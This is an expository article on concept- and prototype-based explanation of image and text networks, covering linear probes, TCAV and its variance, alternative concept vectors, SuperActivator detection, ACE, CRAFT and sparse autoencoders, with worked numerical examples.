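# Concepts and prototypes as human-interpretable features of image and text networks

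## Why a network's features need translating

Concept-based and prototype-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Neural networks that classify images or process text compute with long lists of numbers, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why a network labelled a photo "zebra". Concept-based methods restate the computation in terms of concepts, properties a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped" or "complains about price". Prototype-based methods restate it as a comparison with prototypes, typical examples or parts of them.

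### From a photo to a score

ResNet-50 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand labelled classes. A photo of a zebra enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, mostly by taking weighted sums, and training sets the weights. Through the network, the grid becomes coarser and each position is described by more numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list sizes of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers at each, later 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048.

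An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. It corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each number is the output of a single neuron, although in image networks researchers also use "neuron" for a whole channel, which is one detector applied at every position of the grid.

The network computes one number per class, the class score or logit, from the last activation vector, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. If h stands for the layers up to some chosen point and g for the layers after it, the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the photo, h(x) its activation vector and g(h(x)) the logits. The gradient of the zebra logit gives, for each pixel value or each entry of h(x), the rate at which the logit would rise if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same.

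A language model processes a film review in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Here each logit corresponds to a possible next token instead of an image class. The logit of a word like "great" minus that of a word like "terrible" measures how favourable the continuation is.

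### Why a direction can stand for a property

Researchers test whether an activation vector encodes a property by fitting a probe, a linear classifier that takes the vector as input and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system. For a yes-or-no property such as "striped", the probe computes w · z + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector z plus a constant, and classifies the input as striped when the result is above zero. The weights w have as many entries as z, so they define an arrow in the same space. The points where the result equals zero form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side. A step along w raises the result more than a step of the same length in any other direction, and a step parallel to the boundary leaves it unchanged.

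Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the ImageNet classes at successive depths of ResNet-50. The error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block. No layer can add information about the photo that the pixels lacked, but depth makes the classes readable by a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the picture.

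The film reviews show how stable such a direction can be. Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. One used a probe, and another subtracted the average vector of negative adjectives from the average vector of positive ones. In GPT-2's first layer, the cosine similarities between the five results were 0.73 to 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with at most 0.02 with a random direction. When the team added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction to the activations, the model's continuations of a glowing review became steadily more hostile and stayed fairly coherent.

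The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature of a network is a direction, and the weak version holds that some features are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list evidence for directions that represent sentiment, gender, truthfulness and the latitude of places. They also list counterexamples to the strong version, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features.

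A probe can also fail because the person who designed it chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell "white stone" from "black stone" were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" were right 99 per cent of the time. The survey concludes that a claim about a linear feature makes sense only when the model, layer, feature definition and test inputs are stated.

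### Why single neurons are poor units

Some neurons come close to standing for one property, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They found detectors for curves in the early layers and for dog heads later on, but also a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that they generated to excite this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle quality that cats and cars share.

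The share of polysemantic neurons depends on the network and the measure. *PURE* (2024) sorted the images that most strongly activate each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of an image classifier. A few hundred neurons looked clearly polysemantic, while others responded to one thing, such as human arms. In CLIP, a network that matches images with text, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the typical neuron responds to a wide range of objects, including cellphones and rulers.

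The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated properties is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, with each neuron contributing to several directions. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where a neuron that responds specifically to cars feeds a group of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

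Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat in the input adds (1, 0) to its activation vector while happiness adds (1, 1). The first neuron's value rises in both cases, so it is ambiguous on its own. But a probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for the cat and 0 for happiness, and a probe with weights (0, 1) gives 0 for the cat and 1 for happiness. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the same two properties to show that stored directions can overlap, as long as the probe for each is at right angles to the direction of the other. With more properties than neurons, the separation is no longer perfect. However, while a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, it has room for exponentially many that are nearly so. This is why most work on inner features looks for directions and treats a single neuron as one special direction among many.

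### What pixel and word attributions leave out

An attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The oldest kind for images, the saliency map, is a heat map of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Other methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the score changes.

Such maps can expose a bad classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes one meant to tell huskies from wolves that instead output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photo. A map that highlights the snow and not the animal is enough to reveal this problem to a user. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends attribution for triage, debugging and a first audit.

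Suppose an attribution map highlights a zebra's flank. The network's score for "zebra" may depend on the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of a horse-like body, and the map would be the same in all three cases. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with a photo of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map marked the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but nobody could tell from it whether their colour or their shape mattered. The paper describes such maps as showing where the important features are without showing what they are. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a clearer example, in which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" were essentially the same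 for one photo of a dog.

The gap between place and content is wider still for text, because the activation vector at a word may not hold the word's meaning in isolation. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts on the negative side of the sentiment direction and moves to the positive side as later layers take in the negation. Using one of their sentiment directions, Tigges and colleagues found this kind of flip in 96 per cent of 27 examples. They also found that sentiment collects at commas and names, which have none of their own, so a reader who sees a comma highlighted could not guess that its vector carries sentiment. On a set of real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction everywhere cut the model's above-chance accuracy by 76 per cent, and removing it only at commas cut it by 36 per cent.

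Attribution maps may also be wrong about which parts of an input mattered. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows four attribution methods applied to one hostile film review and one text classifier, and the highlighted words vary by method. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the methods for images, notes that many of them draw similar maps even after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. *Feature salience* (2026) found that maps for image classifiers gave conspicuous watermarks and differences in lightness high importance in every setting it studied, often two to three times the average for the image. Its experiments cover only one family of networks, with the methods at their default settings, so they do not show that all attribution is unreliable, but they do weaken the general claim that a map reveals what a network has learned.

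Even a better map would only explain a network's output in terms of pixels. The explanation needs a different unit, such as a concept. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives an example in which an image classifier labelled an ox a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit, so a person can see at once what went wrong.

### Interpretation as a map between two spaces

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) framed the problem in a way that much later work adopted. The state of a network is a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and neuron activations. People think in another space, E_h, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from E_m to E_h, and when the function is linear, they call this linear interpretability. They expected that an interpretation might not explain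 everything that happens in E_m and would never cover every concept people have.

The problem with E_h is that nobody can write down its axes, and Kim and colleagues themselves call the set of concepts unknown. They therefore let a user define a concept by a set of examples. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) drops E_h and defines a concept as a function c that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1. For the concept "stripes", c(x) is near 1 for a photo with stripes and near 0 for one without. An extractor e then computes a number between 0 and 1 from the activation vector h(x). When a user has specified the concept in advance, the extractor is better the closer e(h(x)) is to c(x). The extractor doesn't have to be linear, so the definition also allows features that are not directions.

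The methods differ in which end of the map they fix first, and the zebra shows the four main answers to the question of what units to use:

- **The user's concept.** A person collects pictures of striped things, finds the direction that separates their activation vectors from those of other pictures, and tests whether the zebra logit rises along it.
- **The network's own feature.** An algorithm breaks activation vectors down into recurring components without any labels, and a person looks at the photos that excite one component most and names it "stripes".
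- **A compulsory named concept.** The builders make the network predict "striped", "hooved" and other listed concepts first and compute the zebra score from those predictions, an arrangement known as a concept bottleneck model.
- **A typical example.** The network compares parts of the photo with stored examples, such as a striped flank from a training picture, and computes the zebra score from the similarities.

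The user's concepts and the network's own features are mostly used for post hoc explanation, which takes a trained network as it is. Compulsory concepts and typical examples usually belong to explanation by design, in which the builders put the explanatory units into the network. Kim and colleagues chose the post hoc route because building a new network may be costly for someone who already has one that works well, but they conceded that it is hard to ensure that a post hoc explanation reflects what happens inside the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues for explanation by design.

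*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) points out that a probe and a concept bottleneck perform the same operation on an activation vector, a weighted sum passed through a squashing function. With a probe, someone uses extra labelled data to attach the meaning after the network is trained, whereas a bottleneck's training objective includes the concept labels from the start.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input ("in this photo the stripes raised the zebra score"), and a global one concerns a whole class or the whole network ("stripes raise the zebra score in most photos of zebras"). Saliency maps are local. Kim and colleagues ask what anyone should conclude about the importance of ears when they are brighter in one cat's map than in another's. Their method, TCAV, gives a single number for each pair of concept and class. But a global result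 doesn't show which concepts mattered in a particular photo. Achtibat and colleagues designed their method to give both local and global explanations.

The field has four recurring disputes, about meaning, reliance, completeness and usefulness. The first is whether a unit labeled "striped" responds to stripes and little else. The second is whether the network uses a feature for the output in question, since it can contain one without using it. The third is how far the chosen units suffice to reproduce the network's outputs. The fourth is whether the explanations help people understand the network better or make better decisions.

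## Concepts chosen by the user and located as directions

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure whether a concept such as "striped" raises a trained network's score for a class such as "zebra". The method's main attraction is that it requires little. It is post hoc, so a company can use it on a model already in service. The user defines the concept with examples, so it need not appear among the class labels or in the training data. In some of the original tests, 30 pictures from an image search were enough. TCAV produces one number for a whole class. Users can also test suspicions that the network's builders never had, for instance that the score for "apron" depends on whether the wearer looks female, but they have to think of the concept first.

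### From example pictures to a TCAV score

The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, walls and fish, and a second set of random pictures. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activation vectors at one chosen layer. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives 100,352 numbers per picture across all grid positions. Next, the user fits a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two sets of vectors. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector (CAV), written v, which points towards the concept's side of the classifier's boundary.

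The user should test the classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on before relying on v. If it can't tell striped pictures from random ones, the layer has no usable direction for stripes. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. Another check is to sort new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activation vectors and the CAV. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the CAV had captured business clothing.

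The next step requires photos of zebras. For each photo x, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where h(x) is the photo's activation vector and g computes the zebra logit from it. This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit rises when the activation vector moves slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is above zero. A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every zebra, a score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect.

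Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV is (1, 0). Each sensitivity is then the first entry of the gradient, so a photo with the gradient (0.8, −0.4) has a sensitivity of 0.8. If five zebra photos have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02, four of the five are positive and the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so five photos with a sensitivity of 0.001 each would give a score of 1.0. A high score therefore shows that the effect is consistent across the class, but the effect may still be tiny.

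### Significance tests and relative CAVs

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random, and such a meaningless CAV can still produce an extreme TCAV score. If the gradients of the zebra photos resemble one another, a step in almost any direction will raise the logit for nearly all of the photos or for hardly any. Kim and colleagues therefore relearn the CAV many times, typically 500, using a new random set and computing a TCAV score each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple testing. In one layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the concept "dotted" had scored high for zebras, but they discarded it after this test.

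The t-test assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) found that their scores clearly violated this assumption when they applied TCAV to a network that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their concepts included activity in one frequency band in one region of the cortex. They switched to the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, and compared the concept's scores with those of random examples. Either test can show that a score is unlikely to be due to chance. However, significance doesn't measure importance, because over hundreds of runs even a mean of 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5.

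CAVs for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, point in similar directions when each is learned against random pictures, because both also capture hair. To isolate the colour, the user trains the classifier on pictures of brown hair against black hair, which gives a relative CAV. The user can likewise train on striped pictures against a pool of dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means that the zebra logit rises as the activation vector moves away from dots and meshes towards stripes. The score depends on the alternatives in the pool, so it can be interpreted only with a list of them.

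### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. Many of the results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras. Others revealed associations that the networks had learned without explicit labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one concept for race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", especially in the layers closest to the output. "Arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which fits earlier work in which an image generated to activate the dumbbell neuron included an arm. These findings are plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are correct when nobody knows what the networks actually used.

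For a stricter test, the team built a dataset of photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each picture. In one version the caption always named the right class, and in the others a random word replaced it with a set probability. The team trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. To see which it had done, the team tested it on photos without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if the network relied on the object.

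They then learned one CAV for the object and another for the caption, training the caption CAV on pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the object at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the object was high throughout. For cucumbers, reliance on the object grew with the noise, and so did the score. This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses when the candidates are as distinct as a caption and a cucumber, but weaker evidence that it can do so for concepts that usually occur together.

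The team used the same networks to study saliency maps with 50 people recruited on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person judged one network, trained with either no caption noise or complete noise, in six tasks covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, participants looked at four photos with their maps, rated on a ten-point scale how important the object and the caption were to the network, and stated their confidence.

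Participants identified the more important concept from the maps only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not. The experiment shows that people misread these maps and that the TCAV scores were correct, but it does not show that people would have understood the scores, because no participants received them.

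The medical experiment used a network that grades photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. This may explain why the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said that she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance at level 1, but the experiment did not test a corrected network to confirm the cause of the error.

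### Why scores change from run to run

A user who repeats the analysis with new random pictures gets a different CAV and may get a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and conclude that the concept matters, then get 0.5 in another and conclude that it doesn't.

In the invented example, suppose the photo with a sensitivity of 0.02 has gradient (0.02, −0.4). A new random set rotates the CAV by less than six degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.1). The photo's sensitivity is now 0.0199 − 0.04, or about −0.02. If the other four signs stay the same, the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

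Using more random examples makes the CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions and with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments confirmed this for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. The variance of a single photo's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

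In many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off above zero. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is zero or close to it. When the true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny variation in the CAV can change the sign of the estimated sensitivity. These estimates all depend on the same CAV, so their changes are correlated and don't cancel out across the class.

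When the user needs a stable vector, for instance to steer a network, they recommend a single run with as many random examples as is practical. When the user needs a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/s for s independent runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, reject this division of the examples. They trace the instability to the definition of the score, which counts each photo as 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its sensitivity. They replace this value with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The new value rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sensitivity increases, and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero. The constant α determines how steep the rise is. A very large α gives the original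 score, and an α close to zero makes every value close to 0.5.

With α = 1, the votes for the five zebra photos are 0.788, 0.691, 0.618, 0.460 and 0.508, and their average is 0.613. Changing the last sensitivity from 0.02 to −0.02 lowers its vote to 0.492 and the average to 0.610. The score falls by about 0.003, compared with 0.2 in the original version.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose α = 1, since a score fixed at 0.5 would never change. A better α reflects how precisely the user knows each sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its standard deviation, the typical amount it varies when someone relearns the CAV, and then apply Φ. If this standard deviation were 0.1 for all five photos, the sensitivity of 0.8 would be eight standard deviations above zero and count as a full vote, while 0.02 would count as 0.579. The score would be 0.747, and the change of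 sign would lower it by about 0.03. If the sampling errors are normally distributed and the user has no prior expectation about the effect, each vote equals the probability that the photo's true sensitivity is positive.

They object to dividing the examples among runs because each run then has fewer examples and produces a noisier CAV. Noise makes the numbers of positive and negative signs more equal, so the average score of a concept with a real effect moves towards 0.5. Averaging over runs reduces the variance but introduces this bias. With a flatter version of their function, a single CAV gives the same expected score as the multi-run method, with no more variance.

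They tested this on CUB, a collection of bird photos with labelled attributes, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 newly trained CAVs per setting. The original score varied most, and the flatter version of α-TCAV varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so a user who only wants to rank clearly different concepts gains little from the new score. The results could also differ considerably depending on whether they balanced the bird species in the reference examples, and smoothing cannot remove that dependence.

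Which recommendation to follow depends on the score. With the original score, it is sensible to split the examples across several runs and average the results. Smooth votes remove that reason for splitting, so it is then better to train one CAV on all the examples.

### Other ways to compute the vector

A classifier's weights can also point in the wrong direction for a sensitivity test. In the earlier two-neuron example of cats and happiness, a probe with the weights (1, −1) detects cats and ignores happiness, but a cat moves the activation vector along (1, 0). If the gradient of some logit is (1, 2), adding a cat raises the logit, while a step along (1, −1) lowers it. A user who took the probe's weights as the CAV would therefore report the wrong sign for the logit's sensitivity to cats.

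In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call signals such as happiness "distractors". A classifier adjusts its weights to them because it is trained to separate the two sets of examples. Their alternative, PatternCAV, reverses the regression and predicts each entry of the activation vector from the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the result is the average activation vector of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the cat example, this gives (1, 0) if happiness is equally common in both sets.

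Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector with a known direction, using concepts that they could insert and remove. They added timestamps to 1 per cent of the melanoma photos in a collection of skin images, brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group, and used synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part. The true direction was the change in the activation vector between a picture without the concept and the same picture with it. They examined all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, although the support vector machine separated the examples better. A CAV can therefore pass the check on classifier accuracy and still be a poor estimate of how the concept changes the activations.

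*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) also uses averages, but mainly to save time. The last layer of one recent image network gives more than a million numbers per picture, and a significance test can require hundreds of CAVs. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the concept and random examples from the average of the concept examples. The overall average lies on the line between the concept average and the random average, so FastCAV and PatternCAV give the same direction when they use the same examples. FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than the support vector machine.

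The team also proved that the two methods give the same vector under assumptions they admit are strong. The activations of both groups must be normally distributed with an equal spread in all directions, the groups must be the same size, and the layer must have so many dimensions that nearly every example helps determine the classifier's boundary. In their experiments, the vectors and the resulting explanations were similar even though real activations need not meet these conditions.

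Wenkmann and Garreau also found that the different methods gave very similar vectors, and that the difference of averages was the most stable for a given amount of computing. This is hard to reconcile with the clear gap that Pahde and colleagues measured. But methods can agree without being right, and of the three teams only Pahde and colleagues compared their vectors with a known direction. A difference of averages is therefore the better default for a sensitivity test, but a classifier is still better for detecting a concept.

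All these methods assume that a single direction can represent the concept. If the concept's examples form two clusters with other inputs in between, no flat boundary can separate the examples from those inputs. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space whose boundary can be curved. They learn the boundary with a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that uses similarities between examples. They report that regions match the distribution of a concept's examples better than directions do, and that global explanations based on regions agree better with human annotations. In Wenkmann and Garreau's measurements, the computing time for regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, while for CAVs it grows in proportion to the number. A region also provides no single direction that a user could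 add to the activations to steer the network.

### Concept vectors for text

For text, the user collects words or passages instead of pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau used a film-review classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and defined their concepts with hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They also learned concept vectors from two layers of SmolLM2, a small chat model. The sensitivity test then works as it does for images, using the logit of either a class or a next token.

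A text network produces one activation vector per token, so the user has to choose how to represent a whole passage. Common choices are the average over all tokens, the last token, and a special summary token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that all of these lose much of the signal. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation vector with the concept vector. In a passage labeled "joy", a few tokens scored extremely high, but many others scored no higher than tokens in passages without joy.

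The result was the same for images, which the models in this study split into tokens, one for each patch. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, only about 40 per cent of the tokens inside a concept's region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even in the best layers. However, most images that showed the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators. They declare a concept present if the highest token score in the passage or image exceeds a threshold, which they set for each concept using labelled examples.

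They compared this rule with the alternatives on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that processes both images and text. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Data | Average over tokens | Summary token | Asking the model directly | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
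| COCO (everyday photos) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| PERSUADE (argumentative essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (texts with emotion labels) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token was the best indicator on all three, although an F1 of 0.45 for emotions means many errors. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold let through only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens that belonged to the concept. A lower threshold let through more of these tokens but too many unrelated ones.

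Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern through attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. Some attention heads, the units that carry out this step, read and write along the concept's direction. In a simplified mathematical model of such a head, the difference between two tokens' scores grows by a factor greater than 1 at each layer. When a few tokens already score well above the rest, the differences among the high scores grow fastest. After many more layers the highest scores would become relatively equal again, but real networks have too few layers for that to happen. Consistent with this, disabling these heads reduced the gap between the highest tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain where the initial differences between tokens come from.

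The experiments measured how well the highest-scoring tokens reveal a concept, not whether the model's output depends on it. They do suggest that TCAV should not average over all tokens by default when applied to long texts. The results were similar for several kinds of concept vector, except those from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions. For these directions, changing how many of the top tokens passed the threshold made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is because training a sparse autoencoder already encourages each direction to be active on few tokens.

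## Features discovered in the network and named afterwards

A concept activation vector can only test a concept that someone has thought of, but a network's output may depend on one that nobody would have guessed. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used a method that doesn't require users to collect example images of a concept, and found two main components behind the shovel score. One was dirt, which is common in photos of shovels. The other was ski pants, which few users would have thought to test, but which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. For the class "chain saw", the components included jeans, vegetation and human heads as well as the engine and the blade.

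In discovery methods, an algorithm finds a component first and a person names it afterwards, which is the reverse of TCAV. Because nobody has to collect examples of a concept beforehand, these methods can cover far more of the network than testing a list of suspected concepts would. But a component may not match a single human concept, and its name is a guess that needs testing.

### Clusters of image segments

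*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that automates the collection of examples for TCAV. ACE takes a set of photos of one class, such as zebras, and cuts each photo into segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels. It usually does this at several resolutions, so that some segments cover a whole flank and others a few stripes. It then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space around it with a fixed value, and records its activation vector at a chosen layer.

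ACE then groups segments whose activation vectors lie close together. A common method is k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres in activation space and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. ACE discards segments unlike the rest of their cluster, and also discards unrepresentative clusters, such as those whose segments all come from one photo. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV measures its importance for the class.

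*ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool that runs ACE. By default, it samples 50 images per class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. It then groups the resulting segments, about 7,250 per class, into ten clusters averaging about 725 each.

Ghorbani and colleagues report that the concepts were coherent, meaningful to people and important for the network's predictions. But they acknowledge that automatic segmentation can return segments that are meaningless or mix several textures and objects. A person could select the meaningful segments by hand, but this would add back much of the labour that automation saves.

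Fel and colleagues also object that the value used to fill the space around a segment may itself affect the activations, that the clean-up may throw away useful information, and that the user has to choose the layer in advance. They add that ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, so a segment that shows a striped leg against grass must count as stripes, leg or grass, even if its activation vector reflects all three.

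### Activations as sums of parts

CRAFT, a method by Fel and colleagues, can represent a piece of an image as a mix of several concepts in different amounts. It uses rectangular crops instead of segments because many image networks process such crops during training. To find concepts for zebras, for example, it takes crops from photos that the network classifies as zebras, whether or not they show zebras, because the network's mistakes can reveal what it has learned.

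The method requires a layer whose activations are never negative. This is true of any layer that ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over the grid positions and stacks the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, such that

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one crop. The algorithm minimises the sum of the squared differences between A and UW. It alternates between U and W, improving one while holding the other fixed. The solution it finds is good but not necessarily the best.

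Suppose a layer has three neurons and W has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 3). The crops with the largest amounts of the first direction show stripes, and those with the largest amounts of the second show grass. A crop with the activation vector (2, 3, 4) is then one part of each:

1 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 3) = (2, 3, 4).

Its row in U is (1, 1). A crop with the vector (4, 3, 5) contains two parts stripes and one part grass, so its row is (2, 1). The third neuron is active for both concepts, so it would be ambiguous on its own, but the factorisation separates the two concepts.

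To explain a new photo, the user keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each direction that best rebuild the photo's activation vector. For the vector (2, 3, 5), the best amounts are about 1.11 of stripes and 1.15 of grass, which give (2.22, 3.44, 4.56). The two directions do not capture the remaining difference, which may matter for the network's output.

Banning negative numbers makes the result easier to read. With them, an explanation might describe a photo as three parts stripes minus two parts grass, which is hard to picture. Fel and colleagues add that the ban encourages zeros in both matrices, so each crop tends to contain only a few concepts.

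The layers closest to the output tend to blend the features of a class, because the network has to separate whole classes there. A component from such a layer may therefore combine several concepts. When a component is unclear, CRAFT selects the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer.

Fel and colleagues tested whether this second step helps by asking people to pick out which of five crops came from a different concept of the same class. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 75 per cent for the sub-concepts, while the 37 lay participants scored 61 and 67 per cent. Only the lay participants' improvement was statistically significant. In another task, people chose whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or with the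 broader group. Experts and lay participants both chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. The components are therefore much more coherent than random groups of crops, and the second step probably makes them somewhat more coherent.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually find a small number of concepts for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of directions from activation vectors of every kind of input. It is a small separate network, and its training leaves the original network unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation vector z into a list of strengths u, and its decoder turns u back into an approximation of z:

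u = ReLU(Ez + c)

ẑ = Du + d

E and D are matrices of weights, and c and d are lists of constants. Each entry of u belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Because of the ReLU, a latent's strength is either zero or positive. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ),

where m is the number of latents. The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty on the total strength. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the rebuilt vectors less accurate. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

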